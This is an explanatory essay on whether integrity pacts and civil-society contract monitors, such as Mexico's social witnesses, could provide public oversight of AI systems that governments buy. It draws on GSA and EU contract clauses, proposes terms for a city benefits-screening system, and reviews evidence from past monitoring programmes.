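# Independent civilian monitors in AI deployment contracts

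## What a civilian monitor is, and the case for having one in AI contracts

A civilian monitor is a person or civil society group, outside both the government and its supplier, with the right under a public contract to watch how officials award the contract and how the supplier carries it out. Some writers call this a "civic monitor" or "independent external monitor". The monitor reads documents, attends meetings, visits the site and publishes its findings, but cannot veto or cancel anything. Governments have used such monitors for dams, tramlines and medicine purchases. The question here is whether they could also give the public credible, continuing oversight of the AI systems that governments buy and use.

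The role of civilian monitor grew out of the integrity pact. *The Integrity Pact* (Greco, 2024), a blueprint for the anti-corruption organisation Transparency International, describes the pact as a public agreement among the contracting authority (the public buyer), the companies that bid, and the monitor. The authority and the bidders promise to refrain from corruption and collusion and to report wrongdoing. The monitor checks whether they keep the promise and tells the public. Much of this work involves reading documents, including the government's tender documents, the bidders' proposals and the evaluators' assessments of the bids, but monitors also visit building sites and contractors' offices (Jiang, 2018, *Integrity Pacts*).

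The Basel Institute on Governance's *About Integrity Pacts* records some pacts that have no monitor and others that use a complaints channel instead. Monitors don't always come from civil society. Some authorities have hired technical experts directly, and the Basel Institute reports that in India retired civil servants do the job unpaid. Greco thinks a civil society group should lead because of its "presumed independence" from both sides, whereas a government body or private firm would invite doubt about its impartiality. Non-profit status does not guarantee independence, however. García Aceves (2021), in *Safeguarding EU-funded investments with Integrity Pacts*, is stricter and rules out businesses, media organisations and any group with a political affiliation as leaders.

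Mexico's version of the monitor is a registered social witness (*testigo social*). Under the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley de Adquisiciones, Arrendamientos y Servicios del Sector Público* (2025), the country's current procurement law, the federal anti-corruption ministry recruits witnesses through a public call and keeps a register of them. A witness must take part in every public tender worth more than five million UMA, an official unit used in Mexican law instead of peso amounts, though the government may waive this where secret information bears on national security. Witnesses may speak at each stage, and their final report goes onto the government's procurement platform within ten days. The tender legally ends when the authority announces the winner, so the witness's role ends before the company has delivered anything, except for following up on the witness's own recommendations. A pact can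 continue through delivery, and Greco would prefer that it did.

Transparencia Mexicana's *¿Qué es ser un testigo social de la Transparencia* (2012) defines the social witness as someone who represents society in an honorary capacity and whose presence attests that a given fact is true. It concedes that society has not delegated anyone to this role.

Transparency International conceived the integrity pact in the 1990s. Its Mexican chapter, Transparencia Mexicana, brought the pact to Mexico around 2000 and added the social witness. According to Transparency International's *Integrity pacts and Social Witnesses in Mexico*, the two were first used together in December 2000, when a possible volcanic eruption was affecting the price of Mexico City's insurance. Within days, the chapter had assembled a technical team to review the market and arranged a pact between the authorities and the insurers.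 *Los testigos sociales* dates the federal guidelines for witnesses to 16 December 2004. In 2009, the government made witnesses compulsory in federal purchases above a set value. By Greco's count, pacts have been used in at least 28 countries.

### The parties to an AI deployment contract

A public body obtains and operates an AI system under an AI deployment contract. Templates for such contracts are recent. One is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document for public buyers with a disclaimer that it is not the Commission's official position.

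On paper, the contract is between the contracting authority and the vendor, meaning the company that signs it and supplies the system. Contract templates differ on who counts as the vendor. The European Commission's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses* (2023), an earlier draft, defines the supplier as whoever supplies the AI system under its own name or trademark. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of US federal agencies, treats the contractor as whoever contracts directly with GSA.

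Neither definition need cover the model developer, the company that made the underlying AI model. The American drafters evidently noticed this, and their revised version of June 2026 sets separate duties for four roles in the supply chain of a large language model (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider). Even so, some of these companies may have no contract with the government and may not even know that they are supporting a government contract, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a suppliers' association, responded to it in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

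Suppose a city, the contracting authority, buys an AI system to screen 10,000 benefits claims a month. The vendor built the system on another company's model, and that company, the model developer, has no contract with the city. The city's contract with the vendor names a local civil society group as monitor. If the system misjudged one claim in a hundred, that would affect 100 claimants a month, or 1,200 a year, and a claimant who was refused might not know that software had played a part.

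Public bodies get some AI without a contract like this one. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on vendor-controlled early warning systems in education, lists the routes: purchases cheap enough to escape oversight, subscriptions, and philanthropic donations. Any of these can add AI features to existing software without triggering a review. A monitor whose right to inspect comes from a contract would have no such right in these cases, so the argument below covers only AI that a public body has formally bought.

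### How a civilian monitor differs from other overseers

Civilian monitors would be one of several kinds of overseer, which differ in who appoints them, what they may see, and whom they report to. The table shows the typical case for each kind.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | What it may see | To whom it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian monitor | The contracting authority, a ministry or an outside funder, often after an open call | The documents, meetings and sites that the contract or procurement law opens to it | The public, and the competent authorities when it suspects an offence |
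| Government inspector | The state | Whatever the law lets it demand | The state, and often the public |
| Auditor hired by the vendor | The vendor | Whatever the vendor agrees to show | The vendor, which decides whether to publish |
| Advisory ethics board | The company or agency it advises | The questions and papers that its host brings to it | Its host |
| Embedded evaluator (an outside tester working inside an AI company) | The tester's own organisation, by agreement with the AI company | The company's systems and staff, from the inside | The company, and the public as far as the agreement allows |

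An inspector has more power than a civilian monitor. Privacy International's *Oversight* calls for each public-private technology partnership to answer to an independent body, perhaps the national data protection authority, that could audit the technology and reject new uses of it. A civilian monitor could only object to a new use. *Oversight* also calls for a "civilian control board", whose job would differ from a civilian monitor's. Its members would be people affected by the technology, who would seek the community's consent and voice its grievances. *Oversight* does not ask that they read the vendor's papers. The draft principles that Davies (2025) put up for discussion in *Washington Workshop* also concern participation, specifically how affected communities might get a say in what AI the state buys. It is worth having both a say in a purchase and a way to check how it is carried out,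 but a group could easily have one without the other.

Ethics boards vary more than the table suggests. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026) was written by a founding member of the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by the social media company Meta about what may stay on its platforms. Meta chose many of the board's first members, remains the only contributor to the trust that funds it, and is not bound by its broader recommendations. But the board's rulings on individual cases do bind Meta, and it now recruits its own members, so it is much closer to a civilian monitor than a purely advisory panel is. The article also mentions OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which falls far short of a civilian monitor on the reporting test because its decisions are not public.

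A monitor can be called independent without reporting to the public. Under the 2021 anti-corruption standard of the Global Infrastructure Anti-Corruption Centre (GIACC), a construction project's independent monitor sends a detailed routine report at least every three months to the project owner's top management and compliance manager, and to whichever body appointed the monitor. This may be a good way to run a project, but it doesn't inform the public.

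Appointment is the weakest of the tests for identifying a civilian monitor. In Mexico, a ministry registers the social witnesses, and Greco notes that the contracting authority pays them at an hourly rate set by the government. In these respects, a witness looks much like an inspector. But the law excludes serving public servants and anyone who held a federal or state post in the year before applying, and it makes the witness's report public. Civilian monitors differ most clearly from other overseers in that they both see papers the public cannot see and report to the public.

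### The argument for transfer

*Fairness Theatre* offers one reason to include a monitor in an AI contract, though the paper is not about monitors. Public institutions have moved from building AI systems to buying them, which splits up the knowledge that oversight needs. The vendor knows the training data and what the system optimises for, while the institution knows the people on the receiving end and what it owes them. According to *Fairness Theatre*, the contract keeps each side's knowledge from reaching the other's decisions. A monitor with rights against both sides could in principle bring that knowledge together. In the benefits example, the civil society group might learn from claimants that the system keeps stopping claims from people with irregular wages, and then ask the vendor how the system treats irregular wages.

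Another answer is political. The Just Security article argues that companies enforce their own rules when convenient and governments regulate when expedient, so the public needs accountability independent of both, provided in part by civil society watchdogs. Integrity pacts already give watchdogs a formal position. The case for extending these pacts to AI has five premises.

1. *A contract can give an outsider enforceable access.* The important word is enforceable. If the vendor in the benefits example declines to hand over a test report, the monitor must have some way of making it do so, and the right must somehow extend to a model developer that never signed. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, proposes that city contracts include access to documentation, evaluation protocols and system logs for independent review, and, where feasible, to the model's interfaces.

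2. *Such monitors have improved results in public works.* This is the track record that makes the pact worth borrowing. "Improved" has to mean better than the same projects would have gone without a monitor, which is harder to establish than that monitored projects went well.

3. *A vendor can show the monitor what it needs to see in an AI system, and can go on showing it.* Someone watching a motorway contract can compare the road with the specification and the invoice. The benefits system offers no site to visit, and an update might change its behaviour overnight. *The urban right to AI* would have cities treat models as infrastructure under maintenance, with numbered versions and periodic review. The premise needs that, and it also needs a local civil society group to be able to make sense of what it receives.

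4. *Monitors can stay independent.* The group needs money from somewhere and cooperation from the city and the vendor, possibly for years. It must take both without coming to serve the people it watches.

5. *Their findings have consequences.* Say the monitor shows that the system wrongly stopped 100 claims last month. Somebody then has to correct the system and pay the claimants, or face a cost for refusing.

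Calling this kind of oversight credible means accepting all five premises. The standard is this demanding because strength in one area does little to make up for weakness in another. A fiercely independent group has nothing to report if it can't see anything, and even complete access achieves little if the city can safely ignore the group's reports. The premise about public works differs from the others because it concerns the past, not the terms of any AI contract. Monitors might have failed on roads and still do well with software, but then the record of integrity pacts would give no reason to expect it, and the argument would need a different basis.

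The five premises are also less likely to all be true than any one of them is. Someone who gave each an 80 per cent chance and treated them as independent should give all five together only about a 33 per cent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). The premises are surely not independent, since a monitor with firm legal rights probably finds it easier to resist pressure too, so that person's figure should be somewhat higher.

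## How a contract gives an outsider the right to look

The argument for transfer assumes that a contract can give an outsider enforceable access, but a contract generally binds only the people who sign it. Suppose a city and a software company agree that a local group may inspect the software, and the company later changes its mind. If the group never signed, the company may owe it nothing. The group can avoid this by signing too. Many legal systems also let the signatories give a named outsider enforceable rights, if they state this clearly in the contract.

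People who draft integrity pacts have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and their clauses offer some precedent for most of what an AI contract would need.

### The clauses of an integrity pact

Greco describes two ways to set up a pact. In one, the authority and the bidders make separate pledges, and the authority signs a monitoring agreement with the civil society group. In the other, they all sign a single agreement. Greco prefers the single agreement, partly because each signatory explicitly recognises what it owes the others, and he would like the pact to be legally binding in either form. With separate agreements, the monitor has a contract only with the authority, so if a company withholds a document, the monitor may have to ask the authority to complain on its behalf.

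The authority first pledges to obey the law. Greco recommends listing the exact laws, so that nobody can argue later about which ones applied. The authority also promises to publish project documents as the work proceeds, to show the monitor any confidential papers needed for the review, and to disclose what it paid consultants who helped prepare the tender. Officials declare their conflicts of interest, and the authority sets up a channel for whistleblowers.

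Bidders promise not to bribe or collude. They also declare any involvement in corruption over a recent period, perhaps three to five years, name the people who ultimately own the company, and list their lobbying meetings and political donations. Greco concedes that a company's statement about its past guarantees nothing, though a false one may later become evidence against it. Almost all of this concerns the company's honesty. The basic pledge doesn't require a company to explain its product, presumably because a monitor can inspect a road directly. An AI vendor could keep all these promises and still tell the monitor nothing about how its system makes decisions.

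The monitor's own rights come from the monitoring agreement, which covers the stages it may watch and the documents it may see. Greco wants the monitor to follow the project from planning to the end of delivery, or at least until the authority awards the contract. He advises the authority and the monitor to agree in advance on a list of the documents the monitor will probably need and when. They should also name a contact person on each side, set a time limit for answering requests (he suggests 48 hours) and arrange a way to share documents, such as an online folder. Any confidentiality agreement should be temporary and limited to specific information, though it may include penalties for a monitor that breaks it.

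Access to meetings is less certain. In some countries the law bars outsiders from the meetings where officials score the bids and choose a winner, so the monitor has to read the minutes afterwards.

If the authority refuses to hand something over, Greco recommends that the monitor first seek an explanation and a remedy, then go to the investigating authorities if the answer is inadequate or the evidence of an offence is clear. For disputes about the pact itself, drafters have traditionally looked to international arbitration, but it is expensive and few pacts have included it. More recent pacts provide for "amicable negotiation". Pact-specific penalties, such as fines, are rare outside countries like Italy and India, whose law recognises pacts.

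The monitor can still withdraw, which Greco counts among its most important rights. It may leave if the authority or a company obstructs it, for example by withholding information or ignoring its reports. Its departure signals to the public that something is wrong and would probably end the pact, but it also leaves nobody watching. The threat to withdraw is serious, but the monitor can carry it out only once, and a small refusal, such as withholding one document, will rarely justify it. If the pact is a binding contract, the group could presumably also sue, but few civil society groups can afford to go to court over a missing report.

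The agreement also has to address the monitor's pay, which can bias the monitor and can run out. Beke, Blomeyer and Cardona (2015), in *Learning Review Integrity Pacts for Public Procurement*, found that groups struggled to estimate their monitors' workload and to secure enough money for it, and risked having to stop before the project closed. On a building project, the monitor would then miss the last months of work. An AI system may have no clear end date, so a budget that covers only the purchase would leave the monitor with rights it could not afford to use.

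Preparing a pact takes time too. In a European Union project that applied pacts to 18 public projects in 11 countries, monitors using pacts for the first time needed up to a year to prepare one, according to Greco. In Bulgaria and Hungary, which had used pacts before, preparation took less than a month. A city buying software is unlikely to wait a year, so a pact is much more practical if a template already exists.

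### Documents sent and documents requested

The agreed list of documents helps because, in any arrangement of this kind, both ways of disclosing documents have a weakness. An authority can send documents unasked (push) or wait for the monitor to request them (pull). A monitor that relies on pull has to know that a document exists before it can ask for it. Under push alone, it receives whatever the authority chose to send, possibly in enormous quantities.

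Greco's blueprint divides the documents in a typical purchase into those normally public and those normally confidential. The public ones include feasibility studies, the tender notice, the signed contract and, once work begins, progress reports, payments and contract amendments. An authority can send all of these to the monitor and everyone else without waiting for a request. The confidential ones include market studies, budget estimates, the draft contract, the bids and the minutes of the committee that assessed them. A monitor needs a specific right to see these, and the time limit and the confidentiality terms matter for them.

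Public works officials have long produced this set of papers, so a monitor can write most of the list before the project starts. The documents for AI purchases are less standardized. One vendor may test its system separately on each group of claimants and write up the results, while another may never run the test. If the monitor of the benefits system asks the second vendor for "the bias report", it can truthfully say it has none. The contract would have to require the vendor to produce certain documents as well as share those it already has.

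### Two dams in Mexico

In 2002 Mexico's Federal Electricity Commission, the state power company, invited Transparencia Mexicana to monitor the construction and equipment contracts for a hydroelectric dam at El Cajón. Transparency International reports that the two organizations set out the monitor's role in a memorandum of understanding and settled the details for each purchase in service agreements. Transparencia Mexicana then wrote a "Unilateral Declaration of Integrity" for the officials and the bidders to sign, and no company could bid without signing it. The signatories promised not to engage in corruption or collusion, and they granted the monitor access to all information generated in the process.

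Each bidder gave the monitor access directly, in writing, before anyone knew who would win. This solved the problem that the monitor was not a party to the contract. A company has a strong reason to agree to such access while it is competing for a large contract, and much less reason once it has won.

The pact added no penalties to those in existing law, which only prosecutors and courts could impose. Transparencia Mexicana's technical team followed the tender from the preparation of bids to the award. During that time it received complaints of favouritism, and the press reported that the winning bidder did not meet the requirements. The team interviewed people and reviewed the documents, and concluded in both cases that the tender and award had been fair and lawful. This account comes from the monitor's parent organisation, so it is stronger evidence that the team had access to the documents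 than that its conclusion was correct.

In 2006 the commission asked for monitoring again, this time for the US$760 million La Yesca dam. The parties made signing the declaration voluntary because they thought this would do more to encourage integrity among the companies. Anyone who declined would still appear in the monitor's reports, and every bidder eventually signed. None of the bids in the first tender met the requirements, and the monitor suggested closing it and restarting with revised technical specifications. A second tender followed in 2007, and construction ran from 2008 to 2012.

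The bidders at La Yesca were competing for a very large contract from a customer that had made its wishes plain, and a refusal would have been public, so their willingness to sign doesn't show that compulsion is unnecessary. Greco recommends compulsory signature where the law allows it, since otherwise some bidders may not sign, and those who do will compete under different rules from those who don't. For countries that can't compel signature, he points to Bulgaria, where a public "whitelist" records which bidders signed and which did not. A city with only two or three serious bidders for an AI contract might not feel able to turn any of them away, so voluntary signature with a public record may be all it can get.

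### When the law appoints the monitor

The monitor was at El Cajón because the power company had invited it. Federal rules changed this. The 2004 decree put the Ministry for Public Administration in charge of social witnesses. An independent committee accredited them and set any fees, while the ministry kept a register with evaluations of their performance and could remove those who did badly. In 2009 witnesses became compulsory in large federal purchases, and authorities could also request them for smaller purchases of strategic importance.

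The rules gave witnesses access that no single authority could deny them, but took away some of their freedom. Transparency International reports that registered witnesses cannot choose which projects they monitor. They also cannot withdraw on their own initiative, a rule adopted against Transparencia Mexicana's advice. Witnesses are legally required to report any illegal activity they find to the anti-corruption authorities. Independent experts who reviewed the programme in 2018 found the committee's work unclear and short of safeguards against conflicts of interest.

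The 2025 procurement law keeps the register and the compulsory witnesses, but federal law does not cover states and municipalities. There, according to Transparency International, the monitor negotiates a contract with each authority, with clauses on access to information and meetings, payment, and the conditions for withdrawal.

A city that wanted a monitor for its benefits system would be in the same position as the municipalities. It could offer the monitor better terms than the federal rules do, including the right to leave. But a contract can bind only an authority that has agreed to have a monitor. The Mexican government needed a statute to make reluctant authorities accept one.

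### What AI contracts give the buyer

In March 2026, GSA, the US federal purchasing agency, drafted a contract clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that would give the government extensive access to AI. The draft required contractors to report some information unprompted and to provide other information when the government asked for it.

| What the government would get | Push or pull | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
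| A list of all AI systems used in the contract | Push | 30 days after award |
| Documents on how the system decides, how the company tested it for bias, and its known biases and limits | Pull | None stated |
| A report of any security incident | Push | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |
| Notice of a change that materially increases bias or weakens safeguards | Push | 7 days after the company identifies it |
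| Notice of a new company supplying AI | Push | 30 days beforehand |
| Access to a replacement model alongside the old one | Push | 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one |
| The government's own automated tests | Neither, since the government runs them | Any time |

Much of this is what a civilian monitor would want, but some details favour the company. The company had to supply only "existing commercial documentation", so it could meet a request with whatever it had already written. The draft took its definition of an incident from a federal information security law that is mainly about breaches, so a hundred wrongly stopped benefit claims would probably not count as one. The seven days for reporting a harmful change began only when the company identified it. In the benefits example, with one claim in a hundred going wrong, about 23 more people would be affected during those seven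 days, in addition to everyone affected before the company noticed.

Only the government held these rights. The draft also barred it from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it to. An agency that wanted to show them to a civil society group would have needed to change that term, but the draft's list of paragraphs that an agency and a contractor could revise for a particular order did not include the one on documentation.

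The draft did include one useful term, which made the government the owner of everything that went into and came out of the system, including logs. The ban on disclosure covered information that the contractor had provided. So an agency could probably have given a monitor the system's decisions and the records of how it reached them without asking the vendor, as long as privacy law allowed it. A city that copied only the ownership term would still have useful records to share.

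GSA revised the clause in June and announced a final version on 28 September 2026. It took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a departure from its own regulations that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts as well as new ones. The final version keeps the government's right to run automated tests and broadens its right to suspend use of a model. The government can now do so at any time, whereas earlier drafts allowed suspension until the company fixed the problem. The final version also keeps the seven-day notice of harmful changes.

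Two changes made the clause less useful as a template for a monitor. It now applies only to large language models and products built on them, so it would not cover a benefits system that scored claims by an older statistical method. The final version also excludes more from the government's share of the data. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the outputs no longer include "technical system-level generated information" or other companies' proprietary data. A vendor might read the quoted phrase as covering some of the logs a monitor would need.

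The European Commission's model clauses, which grew out of standard clauses that the city of Amsterdam wrote for its own purchases of algorithms, follow a similar pattern. Both sets of clauses are agreements between a public body and its supplier, and they give the right to audit to the public body, which can send an auditor to act for it. A city using these terms could in principle choose a civil society group as its auditor. But the group would then be working for the city, which could keep the findings to itself and hire someone else next time. A civilian monitor therefore needs rights of its own, including the right to publish.

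These templates show that governments can write inspection rights into AI contracts, and the American clause is already in force. Extending those rights to an outsider would take a few extra sentences, which could be modeled on integrity pacts. Getting a company to accept the outsider would be harder, and the dispute over GSA's drafts gives some idea of how that negotiation would go.

### When the model developer has not signed

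In the benefits example, the vendor built its system on another company's model. The vendor may not be able to tell the monitor how that company trained the model or what its internal tests found. That company knows, but it hasn't signed the contract, so the contract doesn't require it to answer the monitor.

Greco argues that in construction, subcontractors who do a substantial part of the work should sign the pact as well. This is reasonable for a firm that pours the concrete for one dam. A model developer may have done most of the technical work behind the benefits system, but it sells the same model to many customers and has little reason to sign a special agreement for one city.

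The usual alternative is a flow-down clause, which requires the vendor to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. GSA tried three versions of this clause within a year.

In March, GSA's proposed AI clause made the contractor answerable for any outside company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if that company was not a subcontractor. In *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) expected this to make negotiations difficult, because commercial AI suppliers "may be unwilling or unable" to change their standard terms for the government. They also expected contractors to raise their prices to cover the added risk and compliance costs.

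The June draft assigned duties by role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) explain in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the requirements had to flow down through the entire supply chain, as far as developers who might have no part in the main contract. This version would have served a monitor best, because developers had duties simply by being developers, but it also drew the strongest objections. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who publish the models' internal values for anyone to download and so may never learn who is using them. ACT (2026), which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted GSA to exempt open developers that do not host a service. It also asked that contractors have to take only "reasonable and practicable steps" and not have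 to override their existing commercial agreements.

Nvidia, which makes AI chips and also publishes models, stated the objection as a principle in a comment that Will quotes: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." GSA largely adopted this principle. Under the final clause, the main contractor passes the duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data. It must use "best efforts" to vet them, and according to the Wiley alert, it can show compliance through subcontract terms that pass on the duties, statements from its subcontractors and records of its own checks.

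Nvidia's principle suits a clause meant to protect government data, because a company that never touches the data can't leak it. But it is the wrong test for a civilian monitor. Suppose the vendor downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers. The developer never sees any benefits claims, so no obligations flow down to it. But if the model treats irregular wages as a sign of fraud, it may well have learned this in training. The monitor could study the downloaded model closely and would still have no right to the developer's training records or test results.

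If the vendor instead sends each claim to the developer's servers, the duties apply to the developer because it handles the data. Even then, terms like GSA's might give the monitor only a signed statement that the developer complies, and the monitor would still want the evidence behind it.

Vendors have other objections that a city should take seriously. Disclosure may expose trade secrets, and according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft exempts them from the duty to supply documents. A broad exemption could make the right of access nearly useless, since a vendor can call almost anything about how its system works a trade secret. Small companies also find compliance harder than large ones do, so demanding terms might leave the city with fewer bidders and higher prices. All these objections concerned disclosure to a government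 that would keep the documents confidential, and companies would presumably object at least as strongly to a monitor that publishes.

GSA also buys for much of the US federal government, and it still narrowed its flow-down terms after companies complained. A single city has far less bargaining power, but it can choose among vendors. Although it has no contract with the developer, it can tell bidders that it will prefer a system whose developer opens its records, and a vendor that wants the sale can then look for one. The first premise is therefore sound for everything that the city and the vendor hold, provided that the city wants a monitor. Access to what the developer holds depends on whether some developer thinks the business is worth the disclosure.

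### Clauses for the benefits system

A city could put the following terms in its tender documents, for every bidder to accept when it bids.

1. *Who signs.* The city, the vendor and the monitor all sign this agreement. It lasts until the city stops using the system. The monitor can enforce its rights itself, without asking the city.

2. *What the monitor receives unasked.* Within 30 days of winning the contract, the vendor gives the monitor a list of every AI model in the system and who made it, a plain description of how the system decides which claims to stop, and the results of tests on different groups of claimants. If the vendor has not run those tests, it runs them. Every month the city sends the monitor the number of claims the system stopped and the number that staff later allowed.

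3. *What the monitor can request.* The monitor can ask the city or the vendor for any other document about how the system treats claims. They answer within 48 hours, with the document, a delivery date no more than ten days away, or a written reason for refusing.

4. *Meetings.* The monitor can attend any meeting at which the city and the vendor discuss the system's errors, performance or updates. If the law requires a closed meeting, the monitor gets the minutes.

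5. *Testing.* The monitor can submit invented claims to a copy of the system and keep the results.

6. *Changes and mistakes.* The vendor tells the city and the monitor at the same time, at least 30 days before it replaces a model and within 72 hours of learning that the system may have stopped claims wrongly.

7. *Secrets.* The vendor can mark particular passages of a document as secret if it gives a reason and an end date. The monitor still reads them. It does not publish them, but it can publish the conclusions it draws from them. It never publishes anything that identifies a claimant.

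8. *Other companies' models.* The vendor obtains the same rights for the monitor from every company whose model it uses. If a company refuses, the vendor states in its bid which documents the monitor will not see. The city publishes that statement and takes it into account when it chooses a winner.

9. *Refusals.* If the monitor thinks a refusal breaks this agreement, it can publish the refusal immediately and take it to an adjudicator whom all three signatories chose at the start. The adjudicator decides within 14 days. If the vendor ignores the decision, the city holds back a tenth of its monthly fee until it complies. If the city ignores the decision, the monitor can ask a court to enforce it.

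10. *Pay and departure.* The city pays the monitor's fee into a separate account a year in advance. It cannot end the monitor's appointment because of something the monitor published. The monitor can leave if the city or the vendor keeps obstructing it, after a written warning, and it publishes its reasons.

The 48-hour limit comes from Greco, and the notice periods follow GSA's March draft, except that a wrongly stopped claim now counts as an incident. The adjudicator is included because withdrawal is too drastic a response to one missing document and a court is too slow. A vendor would probably object most to the monitor's right to publish conclusions drawn from secret passages. If the city gave up that right, the monitor could learn why the system stops claims from people with irregular wages but not be allowed to tell them.

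The term on other companies' models is the weakest of the ten because it lets a vendor admit to a gap and still win the contract. But the city does learn of the gap before it signs. If all the bidders report that the developer will release nothing about how it trained or tested the model, the city can decide whether to use such a system on people's benefits at all.

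## What monitoring programmes have recorded

The argument for using civilian monitors in AI contracts assumes that they have improved results in public works. There is plenty of experience to check this against, since Jiang counts hundreds of monitored purchases in at least 32 countries. Most accounts of those purchases come from organisations that ran or promoted the monitoring. These organisations know the projects best, but they also want pacts to spread, so their accounts are probably more reliable on what monitors did than on what would have happened without them.

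### The European pilot

In 2015 the European Commission and Transparency International agreed to try integrity pacts on projects that the EU partly funded. Transparency International's *Monitoring public contracting* (2022) reports that between 2016 and 2021, 15 civil society groups monitored 18 projects worth more than €920 million in 11 countries. The groups followed 52 procurement procedures (a single project may need several), published 87 reports and made 768 recommendations.

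Monitors often made recommendations after reading a draft. In Slovenia, the tender documents for renovating two hospitals required bidders to write the safety plan for the building work. The monitor pointed out that Slovenian law assigns this to the contracting authority, so that whoever writes the plan has no financial interest in carrying it out, and the authority removed the clause. Transparency International's *Adjust, clarify, simplify* (2021) describes a similar exchange in Italy, where a ministry was planning up to seven separate contracts for signs, multimedia displays and other services at the ruins of Sybaris. The monitor suggested a single tender, and the ministry agreed.

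The safety clause was clearly removed, even without a control group, but it is unclear how many of the 768 recommendations had as good a result. Transparency International's totals cover the recommendations that monitors made, not those that authorities adopted. To assess the authorities' response, it asked monitors how satisfied they were, which doesn't measure adoption. A monitor might be satisfied with a well-argued refusal, or dissatisfied with an authority that adopted nine suggestions and ignored the important one.

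The cost is unclear too. According to Transparency International's *European Union*, a summary of the programme, the Commission's regional policy department paid for all the monitoring, but the summary gives no figure. Beke and colleagues put the cost of two earlier Hungarian pacts at 1 per cent of a €1.3 million nursery refurbishment, or about €13,000, and €40,500 on a €5 million water project, a little under 1 per cent. A city should be careful about budgeting for AI monitoring as a percentage of the contract's value, because 1 per cent of a €50,000 software contract is €500, which might buy a day of an expert's time, however many people the software affects.

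The number of recommendations also has little to do with a project's size or outcome, as a few of the 18 projects show.

| Project | Contracts awarded | Recommendations | Position when the pilot's monitoring ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovation of two hospitals, Slovenia | €3.3 million | 94 | Both finished |
| Services for administering EU funds, Romania | €1.5 million | 69 | Under way, though most recommendations had come too late to adopt |
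| M6 motorway, Hungary | €251.9 million | 18 | Design finished, construction contract active |
| Flood pipelines near Athens, Greece | €5.3 million | 18 | Contract terminated |
| National education platform, Romania | None | 9 | No contract |
| Tisza-Túr flood reservoir, Hungary | €72.7 million | 6 | Construction contract active |

The Slovenian hospitals received one recommendation for every €35,000 of contract value, and the Hungarian motorway received one for every €14 million. This 400-fold difference doesn't measure how useful the monitors were, because the Slovenian monitor may have recorded smaller points or reviewed worse documents. The Greek monitor made as many recommendations as the Hungarian one and persuaded the authority to drop a rule that might have excluded suitable bidders. The contractor still asked to stop after five months, citing missing permits and errors in the feasibility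 study.

A count of recommendations doesn't measure a monitor's effect, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the monitor. Transparency International EU reports that the programme's preparatory phase developed a method for evaluating pacts, but that method was meant to assess transparency and accountability, which can improve while the works themselves go badly. Comparison with other projects is harder still because the authorities volunteered. The Commission invited national authorities that were willing to try a pact, and a committee selected from those that applied. An authority with something to hide would probably not have applied, so if the monitored projects had gone better than average, the reason might have been the kind of authority that volunteers.

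#### A saving on the motorway

Transparency International's clearest claim of money saved comes from the M6 motorway. The Hungarian authority estimated that designing the last stretch would cost €4.9 million. The monitor and an outside engineer compared this with similar projects and proposed €3.2 million. The two sides settled on €4.2 million, and Transparency International counts the €700,000 reduction as a saving.

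But the claimed saving is based on an estimate, and the true figure could be well above or below it. The authority eventually awarded the design contract for €3.6 million. If the winner would have bid that amount anyway, the lower estimate saved nothing. If it would have bid close to the original estimate, the saving was nearer €1.3 million. The monitor had also persuaded the authority to relax a requirement that bidders specialise entirely in motorway design, which may have brought in competitors and lowered the price.

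The monitor had less chance to affect the building work. In October 2020 the authority awarded the €248 million construction contract. Three months later it decided to pay for construction with national money instead of EU money, and the monitor stopped work. A city that buys an AI system with a grant could lose its monitor in the same way, unless the monitor's rights last as long as the system.

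Officials seem to have liked the pilot. The European Commission reports that 15 member states have since committed to using or encouraging pacts, and it has sought a civil society group to run a helpdesk for them. The European Ombudsman gave the project an award for open administration in 2019, two years before the monitoring ended. This is decent evidence that authorities can tolerate working with monitors, which a city might reasonably worry about, but we can learn little from it about whether roads or hospitals got better.

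### Mexico's social witnesses

Mexico has used monitors for longer and has written them into law. Transparency International reports that social witnesses took part in only 637 of the 877,422 contracting procedures the federal government carried out between December 2012 and December 2018, or about 0.07 per cent. Transparencia Mexicana was the witness in 66 of the 637.

The percentage understates the programme's size. Witnesses were compulsory only above a high threshold, about US$22.7 million in 2014 (Cruz-Rubio, 2020, *Citizen participation and public procurement in Latin America*). Their share of federal spending must therefore have been much larger than their share of procedures. Even the figure of 637 may be unreliable, since Cruz-Rubio found no public register of all the cases. The ministry had a duty to keep such a record, while Transparencia Mexicana could document only the procedures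 it had watched itself.

A price threshold would be a poor way to choose which AI systems to monitor, though it makes some sense for dams, where a bigger contract usually means more money to steal. A system that screens 10,000 benefits claims a month might cost far less than US$22.7 million, so it would have no witness under a rule like Mexico's. It would be better to choose systems by how many people they affect and how serious a mistake would be.

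The most impressive figures come from the Federal Electricity Commission, the state power company that had invited monitors to its dams. Transparency International cites a 2006 study by the OECD and the World Bank Institute that credited social witnesses at the company with saving about US$26 million that year and raising the number of bidders by more than 50 per cent.

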